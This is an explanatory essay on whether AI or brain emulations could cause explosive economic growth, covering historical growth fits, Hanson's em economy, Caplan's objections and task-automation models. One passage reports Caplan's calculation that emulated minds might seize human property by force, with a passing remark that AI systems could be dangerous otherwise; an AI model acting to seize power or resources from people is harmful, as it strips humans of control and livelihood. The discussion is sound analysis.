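Garfinkel then fitted the hyperbolic equation to population figures that stop at 1700. The range for *b* ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, the value for plain exponential growth, but excludes the value of about 1 that Kremer found. On these figures, much of the statistical evidence for acceleration comes from the industrial revolution, and we can't tell a hyperbola from a change of mode using one jump. Garfinkel adds that the early data are too poor for this result to be strong evidence either.

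The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied with a calculation that doesn't use regression. If the world grew about fivefold from the year 1 to 1700, the same growth rate from 10,000 BCE to the year 1 would have multiplied it 13,000-fold, turning four million people into 50 billion. No plausible error in the data is that large, so growth must have been faster after the year 1 than on average before it. The calculation shows that growth sped up before industry, but not whether it did so gradually, since a few separate jumps in the farming era would produce the same totals.

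Roodman's main reply was that Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim. Any *b* above zero eventually leads to infinity, not just the value in Kremer's model, where growth is proportional to the size of the economy. A *b* of 0.55 does so within decades. Roodman also objected that arguments about which curve looks better can't be settled unless each side specifies how far, and in what pattern, the data may stray from its curve, because with a large enough error term even the outline of the Manhattan skyline would "fit" the record.

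Roodman nevertheless accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes, but denied that this makes a future explosion less likely. If Hanson's modes each last for a similar number of doublings, and each is about 150 times as fast as the last, then each lasts about 1/150 as long as the one before. A mode in which output doubled every two weeks would last a few months, the next would last about a day, and the sequence would end at a finite date, as hyperbolic growth does.

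Karnofsky similarly argues in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* that replacing the hyperbola with growth modes would somewhat weaken the case for explosive growth, but would still leave a good chance of it this century. He concedes that there is no strong reason to expect the modes to follow a regular pattern. I think that concession matters more for predicting the speed of the next mode than for predicting whether there will be one.

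### Growth since 1960

Both curves predict much faster growth than the world has today. A hyperbola with Roodman's *b* of 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 implies annual growth of nearly 9% in 2026. Hanson's preferred fit implies about 5.7% around 2020, halfway through the transition to 11.6%. The IMF forecasts 3.1% for 2026. If the hyperbola keeps the same *b* but starts from the IMF's rate, it reaches infinity in about 2085 instead of 2047.

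World output doubled about three times in the last sixty years, out of some fifteen or sixteen doublings since 10,000 BCE, so those years matter more to the record than their length suggests. With *b* = 0.55, three doublings should have tripled the growth rate, but it fell from around 5% a year in the 1960s.

Growth has been steady for longer in the richest countries. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy puts growth in their output per person at about 2% a year for 150 years. If Davidson is right that falling birth rates ended the acceleration, AI systems that took the place of the missing people could revive it. But the date of 2047 would then have no special significance, because *b* would depend on machines rather than medieval farmers, and the acceleration would start again whenever those systems arrived.

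Roodman is less sure that population explains the steady period, because American population growth fell by three-quarters between the 1820s and the 2010s without a matching fall in growth in output per person. The steadiness might be a pause of a century or so, or the start of a lasting slowdown. Roodman also simulated an economy that uses up a natural resource as it grows. It accelerates like the others, and then its output collapses towards zero. Past acceleration is therefore evidence that growth rates can change a great deal, but not that the next change must be upwards.

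### How much warning each reading would give

Hyperbolic growth accelerates gradually, so the growth rate of an economy returning to a hyperbolic path should rise for years before becoming explosive. If growth stayed at 3% into the 2040s, Roodman's date would be wrong.

A transition between Hanson's growth modes would come with much less warning. He illustrates a shift to an economy that doubles every 2.3 weeks. The shift first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises that year's growth rate by 6%, as from 3% to 3.2%. The year before, the effect is less than 0.4%. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years up to 2040. Steady growth today is no evidence against such a transition, so figures for world output could hardly disprove the theory in advance.

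Hanson suggests looking for a small part of the economy that already grows at the pace of the next growth mode. The number of scientific journals, for example, has doubled about every 15 years since 1750. World output took around a century to double at that time, but it later came to double every 15 years too. Hanson's candidate in 2000 was computer hardware, which was doubling every one to two years. American computing capacity for AI now more than triples each year. But fast-growing sectors are common, and nearly all of them slow down when the size of the surrounding economy limits them. To avoid this, computing would have to supply what it now buys from other sectors, including labour.

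## Hanson's economy of brain emulations, doubling about once a month

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has given the most detailed account of an economy of copied workers. The workers are brain emulations, or "ems", which are software that reproduces the signals in a particular person's brain. Each em is a digital person in Karnofsky's sense, and Hanson expects an economy of them to double about once a month.

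### What an emulation needs

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson lists three requirements for emulating a brain. Researchers need a scan fine enough to record the type and position of every part of every neuron, a model of how each type of part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and a computer fast enough to run all the models together. Hanson expected the cell models to take longest. The method is appealing because researchers only have to understand how a brain's parts behave, not how the brain thinks.

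Research is still far from emulating a human brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as an emulation only if it produces a brain's behaviour through the same internal causes. No model it rated, of any animal, scored well on all ten of its criteria. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in a worm. Mapping the wiring has gone better. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) mapped the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, which contain 166,700 neurons according to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. Hobbyists soon posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games, but *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) found that most of the demos with available code had no full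 loop from sensation to movement. In humans, researchers have imaged about a cubic millimetre of cortex and fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for young zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

### Growth when factories make the workers

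Extra machines bring diminishing returns today because the number of workers can't grow as fast. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. Hanson argues that an invention confined to one industry therefore can't do much for growth. Even a revolution in manufacturing equipment would lower the cost of less than a tenth of American output. Emulations would remove the shortage of workers, because a factory that makes computers would also be making labour.

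Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, puts this into a version of Solow's growth model:

$$Y = A\,L^{\alpha}K^{\beta}M^{\gamma}$$

Output *Y* depends on technology *A*, labour *L*, ordinary computers *M* and all other capital *K*. Each input's exponent is the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%, so a 1% rise in labour raises output by α per cent. Labour is the sum of human workers and machines intelligent enough to replace them. Nobody buys those machines while they are too expensive, but once they are cheap enough, investors buy them until a machine worker earns the same return as any other computer.

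That return has to cover interest and also the computer's loss of value as newer ones get cheaper. Hanson assumes that interest rates stay constant when growth is steady, so the earnings of a computer fall at the same rate as its price. Putting this into the production equation gives the growth rate of output:

$$g = \frac{g_A + \tilde{\alpha}\,n + \tilde{\gamma}\,p}{1-\beta-\tilde{\gamma}}$$

Here *g_A* is the growth of technology, *n* the growth of the human population and *p* the rate at which computer prices fall. The marks over α and γ show that these weights change when machines take over. Hanson sets labour's weight at 0.25, that of ordinary computers at 0.02 and that of other capital at 0.5. Technology improves by 1% a year, population grows by 1.5%, and computer prices halve every two years, which makes *p* about 0.347. Before machine intelligence,

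$$g = \frac{0.01 + 0.25\times0.015 + 0.02\times0.347}{1-0.5-0.02} \approx 4.3\%$$

Afterwards, computers take over labour's weight as well as their own, and human population drops out:

$$g = \frac{0.01 + 0.27\times0.347}{1-0.5-0.27} \approx 45\%$$

The numerator rises because cheaper computers now make most of the workforce cheaper. The denominator falls because investment can now expand labour too, so any improvement feeds back more strongly into further growth.

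The first four rows of the table give Hanson's results. The last three apply the same formula to other assumptions.

| Assumption | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Humans supply all labour | 16 years |
| Machines supply all labour | 18 months |
| Machines supply most labour, but human-only jobs keep a weight of 0.05 | 27 months |
| Machines supply all labour, and every input's weight is 20% larger | under 6 months |
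| Machines supply all labour, and every input's weight is 28% larger | 1 month |
| Machines supply all labour, and computer prices halve every four years | 34 months |
| Machines supply all labour, and computer prices stop falling | 16 years |

In the last row, where computers stop getting cheaper, an economy with unlimited machine workers grows about as fast as the one without them. This is because Hanson's weights add up to only 0.77, so doubling every input multiplies output by 1.7. Hanson chose diminishing returns to show that growth could jump even on pessimistic assumptions. Economists more often assume that doubling every input at least doubles output, as the Duplicator does when resources are plentiful.

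As the sum of the weights approaches 1, however, the formula can give almost any doubling time. The sum is 0.92 in the row for six months and 0.99 in the row for one month. At 1 or above, no steady growth rate exists. Growth is even more sensitive to the weights in a variant where technology improves with experience. In that variant, moving less than one percentage point of weight from humans to machines cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and moving a full point makes growth accelerate without limit.

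Hanson also checked whether the result depends on machines taking every job at once. In a second model, jobs are ranked by how large an advantage humans have over computers, and machines take them one by one. The change can still be quick. In one example, humans' relative advantage is three times as large in a job three-quarters of the way up the ranking as in one a quarter of the way up. If computer prices halve every two years and output per human grows by 22% a year, machines go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in four years.

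The model therefore gives good reason to think that growth would speed up a great deal if computers kept getting cheaper, but much weaker support for any particular doubling time. It also assumes that new machines and factories are ready as soon as someone pays for them, but a model of an economy that doubles in a month has to include construction time.

### Where the month comes from

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) bases his estimate of a roughly one-month doubling time on two other arguments. One is the historical pattern of growth modes, which suggests a doubling time of one week to one month if the next speed-up resembles the last two.

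The other is an estimate of how fast factories could copy themselves. Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist and colleague of Hanson's, quotes the passage in an Econlib review. Some 3D printers can print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half also took three days, a printer could copy itself in about a week. If the other half took ten times as long, copying would take 33 days. Hanson concludes that present manufacturing could copy itself in a few weeks to a few months, and writes, "I choose an economic doubling time of 1 month."

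The result depends on the factor of ten, which is a guess. With a factor of 100, the printer would need ten months. A printer can't make parts such as motors and electronics, which come from much larger and more expensive factories. Those factories would also have to double, along with the mines and power stations that supply them. The speed at which one machine makes plastic parts therefore doesn't show how fast an industrial economy can reproduce. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which starts from data on American industry, estimates a doubling time of about a year with present production methods.

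Hanson has also drawn other estimates from the historical argument. In the growth paper, Hanson used an earlier projection from the same history, with a median estimate that the economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. Hanson stressed that the uncertainty was large, and growth in 2025 was 3.5%. Hanson gave a looser estimate in a later post, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, that the economy might double "every few months or faster" after a transition of about a decade, sometime in the next few centuries.

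### Wages at the cost of running a copy

As copies compete for work, an em's earnings fall towards the cost of its hardware, energy and cooling. Hanson estimates that once about 1,000 people had been scanned and researchers had found about 1,000 useful adjustments to the resulting minds, no scanned person could hold out for high pay, and nearly all wages would be within a factor of four of that cost.

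The growth model implies the same thing for a whole economy. Machine wages fall with computer prices, halving every two years, while output grows by 45% a year, so the number of machine workers has to double about every ten months. Each worker produces less in money terms but also costs less to run. Labour's share of world income can rise even as each worker's pay falls, because there are so many more workers.

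Hanson compares these wages to those of nearly everyone who lived before industry, but he doesn't think ems would have to go hungry or feel pain, because comfortable virtual surroundings would cost little compared with the hardware for a mind. Wages would be similar under many legal systems, whether ems were free, in debt for their own creation or owned by somebody, and low wages would leave little profit in owning them. A law that restricted copying could keep wages up, but it would need to hold everywhere, since any place that allowed copying would have cheaper labour.

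If employers can copy anybody, they'll copy the best, so Hanson expects most wages to go to about 1,000 "clans", each consisting of all the copies of one original person. Ordinary jobs would go to workers who compete as hard for their positions as today's Olympic champions. Temporary copies called "spurs", made at the start of a working day and ended or retired after it, would do most of the work. A spur saves two-thirds or half of the cost because nobody has to pay for its rest and leisure, but it forgets whatever it learned on the job.

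### A month that lasts 83 years

The typical em would run at about 1,000 times human speed. Hanson thinks the cost of running an em would be roughly proportional to its speed, from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. That is more optimistic than Karnofsky's assumption that faster hardware costs disproportionately more.

An em running at 1,000 times human speed would experience 1,000 months, or about 83 years, in each calendar month. An economy that doubles every month would therefore seem to the em to double about every 83 years, or to grow about 0.8% a year, which is slower than ours grows.

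Hanson expects the whole era to last one or two calendar years, again by analogy with earlier eras. The table uses two years, over which monthly doubling would multiply output by about 17 million.

| Speed of mind | Time it experiences during one doubling | Time it experiences during the era |
|---|---|---|
| One-thousandth of human speed | 44 minutes | 17.5 hours |
| Human speed | 1 month | 2 years |
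| 1,000 times human speed | 83 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,000,000 times human speed | 83,000 years | 2 million years |

Hanson expects an em's mind to become inflexible after a few centuries of experience. The typical em would complete a 300-year career in less than four calendar months, during which the economy would go through between three and four doublings. It would then retire to cheaper hardware and run slowly. If an em ran at human speed, its job would change every few weeks.

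The economy's growth depends on how fast factories can make more of both workers and machines. Hanson calls it a myth that the economy grows quickly because its workers think quickly. If cost is proportional to speed, one em at 1,000 times human speed costs as much as 1,000 ems at human speed and does about as much work in a calendar month.

Hanson puts most ems in a few huge, dense cities because they think so fast. A person reacts in about a tenth of a second, and an em at 1,000 times human speed reacts in a ten-thousandth. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, so two such ems can talk without a noticeable delay only if their hardware is no more than 15 kilometres apart. A ten-hour flight would take more than a year of their experience. In the cities, ems meet in virtual reality and never have to commute. Cooling pipes would fill about half of each city's volume, and the water coming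 out would be close to boiling.

Humans would live elsewhere. They would own most of the economy at first and could live on their investments, whose value would rise about as fast as output. If a person's holdings kept pace with monthly doubling, $1,000 would become about $4 million in a year. Caplan therefore finds it odd that Hanson predicts humans would be "marginalized", since a carmaker's shareholders aren't dominated by the workers who assemble the cars. But anyone who owned nothing when the era began would have no investment income and could no longer earn wages.

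### Caplan's objections

Caplan accepts emulation for the sake of argument but calls monthly doubling the "single craziest claim" in the book. He argues that zoning rules could delay new factories, raw materials and good locations could run short, and if ems were bad at some crucial task, the rest of the economy would have to wait for humans to do it. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the world economy's growth rate, and in a shorter assessment on Econlib he says the world economy will never double in a year, let alone a month.

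Hanson replies in *Caplan on Age of Em* that someone could have made the same argument before farming or industry. Obstacles delayed both, but people eventually overcame them, and growth jumped. Cities and nations would also have a very strong incentive to remove obstacles if the first to do so could soon dominate the world. *The Age of Em* is mainly about what happens after the obstacles are removed.

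In *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin*, Caplan replies that an economy doubling every month would have to overcome an accelerating series of bottlenecks, because bigger and faster changes run into more obstacles. He gives ems a 1% chance of emerging within a century. If they do emerge, he considers one in a million a generous estimate of the chance that they would cause monthly doubling. He also says Hanson is applying growth theory to a situation it wasn't designed for.

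To turn odds of one in a million into even odds, Hanson would need evidence that is a million times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. A pattern with two or three instances and a printer that makes half of its own parts are far weaker evidence than that. But Caplan doesn't derive the one-in-a-million figure from anything, and Hanson can fairly object that it expresses an intuition. Even if we started with much higher odds, such as one in a hundred, monthly doubling would still be unlikely given the evidence in the book.

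Caplan's doubt that growth would even double is harder to defend. China's economy grew by about 10% a year for three decades despite zoning, politics and shortages. It did so partly by adopting technology that already existed elsewhere, but an economy that grew by making more workers and more of the same machines would also be using existing technology. According to Hanson's *Caplan Debate Status*, Caplan seems to agree that standard models predict far faster growth once factories can make substitutes for workers. The two disagree about how much the models leave out, which depends on particular bottlenecks and how long each takes to remove.

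Caplan and Hanson also disagree about who would be copied. Caplan expects employers to choose the most docile workaholics and treat them as slaves. *My Questions For Bryan* quotes him as concluding that at least 90% of the book's details are therefore wrong. Hanson answers that slavery has been rare even under strong competition, and that threats of pain work badly on people who must be creative or show initiative. Caplan points to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked quickly and well in fear of execution. Hanson's better argument is that the first scans would destroy the brain, so either volunteers would have to expect decent treatment or somebody would have to kill people against their will. That protects the first copies more than later ones, who would have no say in what their original agreed to.

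Caplan also questions whether humans would survive to enjoy their investments. If each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property by force, he calculates, the risk would be about 40% in a single human year. That figure requires about 100 generations a year. Ems running at 1,000 times human speed, with 30 years to a generation, would go through only about 33. The risk would then be 15% in one year and 28% over two, which is still high enough to support his argument. Hanson hopes that ems would leave humans alone because both would rely on the same laws and markets, much as workers today don't rob pensioners, but says he can offer few guarantees.

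### Which conclusions need emulations

The growth argument needs only workers that factories can produce as fast as other capital, so it would apply equally to AI that could do the same jobs as emulations, with robots for the physical ones. Trammell and Korinek find that full automation of production would by itself raise growth dramatically, because machines could then make more machines. The price of labour would also fall, since owners of AI systems would have the same reason to keep adding copies. A few successful AI systems could do most of the work, just as a few clans of emulations would.

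Much of the rest depends on minds being human. Ems marry, retire, pursue careers and stay loyal to their clans because they are copies of people, and Hanson assumes that nobody would understand brains well enough to redesign them. An AI system might have no use for marriage, retirement, careers or clans. Fast AI systems would still benefit from being close together, since signal delays affect any computer, but a two-year era feels like 2,000 years only to a mind that experiences time. Caplan's calculation about conquest also assumes rivals with human ambitions, although AI systems might be dangerous for other reasons.

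Hanson also assumed that emulations would arrive before other kinds of AI could match humans. In *The Age of Em*, he expected other AI to be less than halfway to human abilities when ems arrive, which would leave plenty of work for ems. AI has since advanced much faster than brain emulation. If AI can do most jobs before anyone can afford to scan a human brain, the first ems will have to compete with AI workers that are already cheap to copy.

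## Growth models in which AI does every task, and models in which some tasks stay human

How much growth AI workers would cause depends mostly on whether some tasks would still need people. In some economic models machines can do every task, and growth then usually jumps to a much higher rate or accelerates without limit. In others, people keep a few tasks, and those tasks limit how fast the whole economy can grow. Some economists have worked on both kinds of model. Anton Korinek has co-written papers of each kind, and Charles Jones, who now stresses the tasks that people keep, helped to show how full automation could produce an explosion. The economists agree on most of the mathematics but disagree about which tasks would stay human and how badly the economy would need them.

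### How strongly fixed resources hold growth back

The Duplicator's equations need one change to cover full automation. Let *N* stand for machine workers together with the equipment they use, and write output as

$$Y = A\,N^{\alpha}$$

Here α is the percentage by which output rises when *N* rises by 1%. It would be 1 if the economy could double everything it uses, but land and ore are fixed, so α is less than 1, and 1 − α is the weight of these resources. Technology *A* grows at the rate δ*N*^λ*A*^−β, as before, where λ measures how much extra researchers help and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

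Technology can't run ahead of research effort for long. Its growth rate stays constant only while *N*^λ and *A*^β rise in step, so in the long run *A* is proportional to *N*^(λ/β). Putting this into the equation for output gives

$$Y \propto N^{\alpha+\lambda/\beta}$$

The economy spends a fixed share of its output on new machines. If the exponent is above 1, doubling the machines more than doubles the output available for building more of them, and growth accelerates. If it is below 1, growth slows down. The condition for acceleration is therefore

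$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} > 1-\alpha$$

When growth accelerates, technology lags somewhat behind *N*^(λ/β), but the threshold is the same. Without fixed resources, the right-hand side is zero, so ideas becoming harder to find could delay the Duplicator's explosion but not prevent it.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that puts λ/β at about 0.32 for the American economy. The values used earlier for the Duplicator, λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, give 0.31. The other side of the inequality is the weight of natural resources in production, which in competitive markets equals their share of income. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, put that share below 5%, so the condition holds by a factor of about six.

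How soon the explosion would come is a separate matter. Once technology and machines have settled into their long-run relation, output becomes infinite after

$$t^* = \frac{1+\beta}{(\lambda-(1-\alpha)\beta)\,g_N}$$

where *g_N* is the growth rate of the machine workforce at that point. The table uses λ = 0.75, β = 2.4 and a workforce growing by 30% a year.

| Weight of fixed resources | Years until output becomes infinite |
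|---|---|
| 0 | 15 |
| 0.05 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 22 |
| 0.2 | 42 |
| 0.3 | 378 |
| 0.32 | never |

At 5%, fixed resources delay the explosion by three years. But that assumes the resources keep the same weight in production however many machines there are. If machines are a poor substitute for land or ore, the owners of those resources will collect a growing share of income as machines multiply, and output will eventually reach a ceiling. Trammell and Korinek accept this but think it unlikely to matter in the foreseeable future, because the resource share of income isn't noticeably rising. Applying the estimate of λ/β here is also questionable, since it is based on human researchers, not a research workforce that doubles every few years.

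### Automating production and automating research

The inequality also shows why it matters whether AI takes over production or research. The exponent α counts only inputs that the economy can build. As long as people do the work of production, those inputs are machines and buildings, with a weight of about a third. If machines take over production, α rises to about 0.95. Automating research instead lets the economy buy more researchers, so that technology follows *N*.

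| What machines can do | α | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Neither production nor research | 0.33 | Output per person grows by 1.5% a year |
| Research only | 0.33 | λ/β would have to exceed 0.67, so no lasting acceleration |
| Production only | 0.95 | Output grows by 20% a year |
| Production and research | 0.95 | λ/β has to exceed only 0.05, so growth accelerates |

The figures of 1.5% and 20% assume that human researchers improve technology by 1% a year. Growth then settles at 1%/(1 − α), because each improvement raises output, and some of the extra output is invested in machines that raise output further. At 20% a year, output doubles every 3.8 years. That is below the 30% threshold for explosive growth but more than ten times the 1.5% in the first row.

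Trammell and Korinek reach the same conclusion after reviewing a much wider range of models. Automating research speeds up the change that automated production brings, but it may not cause that change alone, because the result depends on how well automated researchers can work in parallel. They also find that full automation doesn't require machines to become cheaper. If somebody can build a machine for every task at some price, however high, wages in a growing economy will eventually rise enough to make those machines worth buying. Trammell and Korinek don't estimate how likely any of this is.

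### The odds that Davidson and Erdil and Besiroglu gave

In 2021, Davidson investigated whether economics gave a good reason to dismiss explosive growth this century. The best survey available seemed to give one, though the experts were not asked about AI or shown how much growth had sped up over the long run. Every expert thought it at least 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100.

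Davidson put about 75% probability on models in which steady growth since 1900 has depended on an ever larger number of researchers. These models imply that growth will decline as population growth slows if there is no advanced AI, but will explode if AI can replace researchers and other workers. Davidson therefore considered both stagnation and explosion plausible.

Davidson put the chance of explosive growth at more than one in three if robots could do any job more cheaply than a person. The main doubts were that a few tasks might be hard to automate and that something else (regulation, slow experiments, the time it takes to move materials) might keep growth below 30%. Davidson thought such a bottleneck was less than 50% likely to hold growth below that level, but had spent little time on the question.

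Erdil and Besiroglu were more confident two years later. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. Their estimate already accounts for the chance that nobody builds such AI, which Davidson's one in three does not. They weighed three arguments for explosive growth against nine objections and found none of the objections decisive, though they took the one about regulation seriously.

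In one of their arguments, cheap AI workers speed up growth without any new ideas. They assume that AI can do a person's work with as much computing as a human brain, using an estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second. Hardware with that capacity cost about $15,000 at the time. Giving labour a 70% weight in production and capital 30%, they calculate that the economy would grow by 30% a year if it saved and invested a fifth of its output, an ordinary saving rate for a Western country.

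The result depends heavily on the price of an AI worker. At $150,000, the economy would have to invest everything it produced to reach 30% growth. At $1,500, with the saving rate still at a fifth, it would grow about five times as fast as at $15,000. The $15,000 covers only computing and electricity, but much of the labour in the formula is physical and would also need robots.

### When automated research could be enough

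An AI company can automate research long before robots can run a factory, so much of the work published in 2026 examines what automating research alone could do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes two claims that people often treat as one. In a self-sustaining acceleration, AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour or computing supplied from outside. In an intelligence explosion, as the paper defines it, AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. A shortage of people, computing or data could stop either, although a richer economy could pay for more computing and data.

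The estimate of 0.32 is an average for the whole economy, and the returns to research on AI and computer chips have been higher. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several research sectors in which progress in one speeds up progress in others. Better chips make AI research more productive, better AI designs better chips, and the extra output pays for more of both. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

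*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, finds that if AI took over just 13% of tasks in every sector, growth would become explosive, and that 8% would double the growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research moves the economy about ten times as far toward the threshold for explosive growth as automating one in ordinary production. In a simulation based on recent AI trends, automating all of software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere leads to infinite output within six years.

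These figures depend on the assumption that no task can hold back the others. In this model, if AI did half of all tasks extremely cheaply, output would keep rising with the number of AI workers, even if the amount of work done on the other half stayed the same. Davidson and colleagues believe bottlenecks are important, but they show that growth can still be explosive if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough.

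Tadepalli, whose model includes tasks that AI can't yet do, expresses the condition for an explosion as two ratios between growth rates that researchers can observe. The first compares growth in software efficiency with growth in research inputs, and the second compares growth in the range of tasks AI can perform with growth in those same inputs. Researchers could therefore check, at least in principle, whether AI research is approaching the threshold.

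Even rapid progress in AI might add little to other kinds of research for some years. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, includes automated research in a model of the American economy up to 2030. In every scenario, automated research raises labour productivity by well under 1%, because research still needs physical work and new ideas accumulate slowly. Korinek, Jones and colleagues regard this estimate as a lower bound because their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation.

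### Weak links

Suppose robots can do everything needed to build a house except the wiring. The wiring is then a weak link, because builders can't finish more houses than electricians can wire, however cheap and fast the robots are.

Economists measure how severe this problem is with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to the others, the economy uses σ% more of it relative to them. When σ is below 1, tasks substitute poorly for one another, and the economy spends less in total on a task that becomes cheaper. It spends more if σ is above 1 and tasks substitute well. With σ = 0, the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions, as in the example of the house.

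Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in a paper first circulated in 2017. In their model, automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only temporarily, and a lasting increase requires continually automating new ones. If AI automated both production and research completely, growth could explode. But if the output of automated tasks is a poor substitute for the output of human tasks, an economy could automate nearly everything and still grow slowly, because spending shifts towards whatever people still do.

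To see how much σ matters, take an economy in which all tasks cost the same, and let machines become *M* times as productive at 95% of them. If the labour and capital devoted to each task stay where they are, output rises by a factor of

$$\left(0.05+0.95\,M^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right)^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

| Productivity gain on 95% of tasks (*M*) | Rise in output, σ = 0.3 | Rise in output, σ = 0.5 | Rise in output, σ = 2 |
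|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.5 times | 6.9 times | 9.3 times |
| 1,000 times | 3.6 times | 19.6 times | about 900 times |
| 1 million times | 3.6 times | 20 times | about 900,000 times |

Output rises almost as much as the machines improve if tasks substitute well for one another. When the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, nearly all of the benefit comes from the first tenfold improvement, because later improvements only add more output from tasks that were already plentiful.

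Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the same reasoning to AI that could do all cognitive work at no cost. They assume that this work makes up half of all labour and a third of GDP. Output then rises by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3, by half if σ is 0.5, and to 3.4 times its original level if σ is 0.75.

The best evidence for a low σ concerns broader categories than individual tasks. Surveys of research on how well capital can replace labour typically put the elasticity at around 0.5. The January 2026 version of Jones and Tonetti's paper adds evidence from computers. Computing power has become vastly cheaper, yet the share of American business income that pays for computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. The recent surge in spending on AI computing suggests a higher σ for now, but the computer share also rose in the late 1990s before it fell.

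Past elasticities may also be a poor guide to the effects of AI that can redesign work. Davidson points out that a company that can't automate a task can sometimes change its product or process so the task is no longer needed. Prefabricated walls with the wiring already inside would eliminate some of an electrician's work, even if no robot could rewire an old house.

### What Jones and Tonetti found

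Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks in several parts of the American economy and estimate how far machines had taken over each one at different dates. Across private business, the estimated share of tasks automated rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. If every task had equal weight and σ were 1, capital's share of income would equal the share of tasks that machines do. But capital's share rose only from 35% to 42%, which fits a much lower σ.

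Combined with productivity data, these estimates imply that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have improved at theirs. Most of the gain from automation therefore comes after a machine takes over a task. If no new tasks had been automated after 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, American business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023.

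Jones and Tonetti call the ChatGPT estimates a "heroic measurement", and in January they described them as the main weakness in their results. If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the data would no longer show that machines had improved appreciably faster than people in private business.

For the future, they model a loop in which new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. The early version became well known for how slow the loop was, with output per person only 4% above its previous trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. The March version assumes that tasks substitute less well for one another (σ is 0.3 instead of 0.5) and runs the simulation at two speeds.

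If machines improve as fast as they have in American business generally, output is 13% above trend by 2060, and growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If every machine improves as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. In that simulation, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless people must always do some essential task. The faster simulation fits badly from the start, because its initial growth is 4.2% a year instead of the actual 2%.

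The two simulations differ so much because they fall on opposite sides of a threshold like the one for fixed resources. Jones and Tonetti calculate a measure of increasing returns that has to exceed 1 for growth to explode. It is 0.95 at the general pace and 2.06 at the pace of computers. At 0.95, with a population growing by 1% a year, growth would climb to 19% a year, but only in the very distant future. At 0.9, it would climb to 9%. Small errors in the historical estimates could therefore greatly change the long-run forecast while barely changing the forecast for this century.

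Whether machines ever take over the last few tasks also makes little difference to output at first. Jones and Tonetti ran versions of their model where people keep 3% of tasks forever, where machines take over everything by some date, and where the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. At the general pace of improvement, output is practically the same in all three for the next 75 years.

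Critics therefore mostly dispute the assumed pace. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) describes a later version of the work in which growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fastest scenario, "Moore's Law Everywhere". The blogger expects automation to come sooner than Jones does, and so expects growth of at least 30% by then. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes more of the disagreement to weak links themselves. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), Jones argues that growth can't accelerate until AI has removed the vast majority of them, since somebody must still decide which equations to solve even if a computer can solve them instantly.

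But an economy with weak links can grow quickly for a while if AI spreads fast enough. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario assumes σ = 0.5 and no advances in robotics. In it, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, American growth reaches 15% a year, and GDP is 32% higher than it would have been without AI. Their modest scenario adds less than half a percentage point to growth. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios.

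### Freed workers and the remaining tasks

The example with 95% of tasks automated assumed that nobody changed tasks. In practice, people whose tasks were automated could move to the remaining ones. If people did all the tasks at first and then all moved to the last 5%, each of those tasks would get 20 times as much labour, and output would rise by a further factor of 20. The total increase would be 72-fold with σ = 0.3 and 400-fold with σ = 0.5.

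A 72-fold increase over 20 years means growth of 24% a year, and a 400-fold increase means 35%. Explosive growth could therefore last a couple of decades despite weak links, if machines take over the other tasks within that time.

Those figures overstate the remaining gains, because machines already do much of the work. By the ChatGPT estimates, people did 19% of tasks in 2023. If all those people moved to the last 5% of tasks, each of those tasks would get 3.8 times as much labour. With σ = 0.3 and unlimited machine output on everything else, total output would rise about 8.5-fold. That is growth of 11% a year if the rise takes 20 years, or 24% a year if it takes ten.

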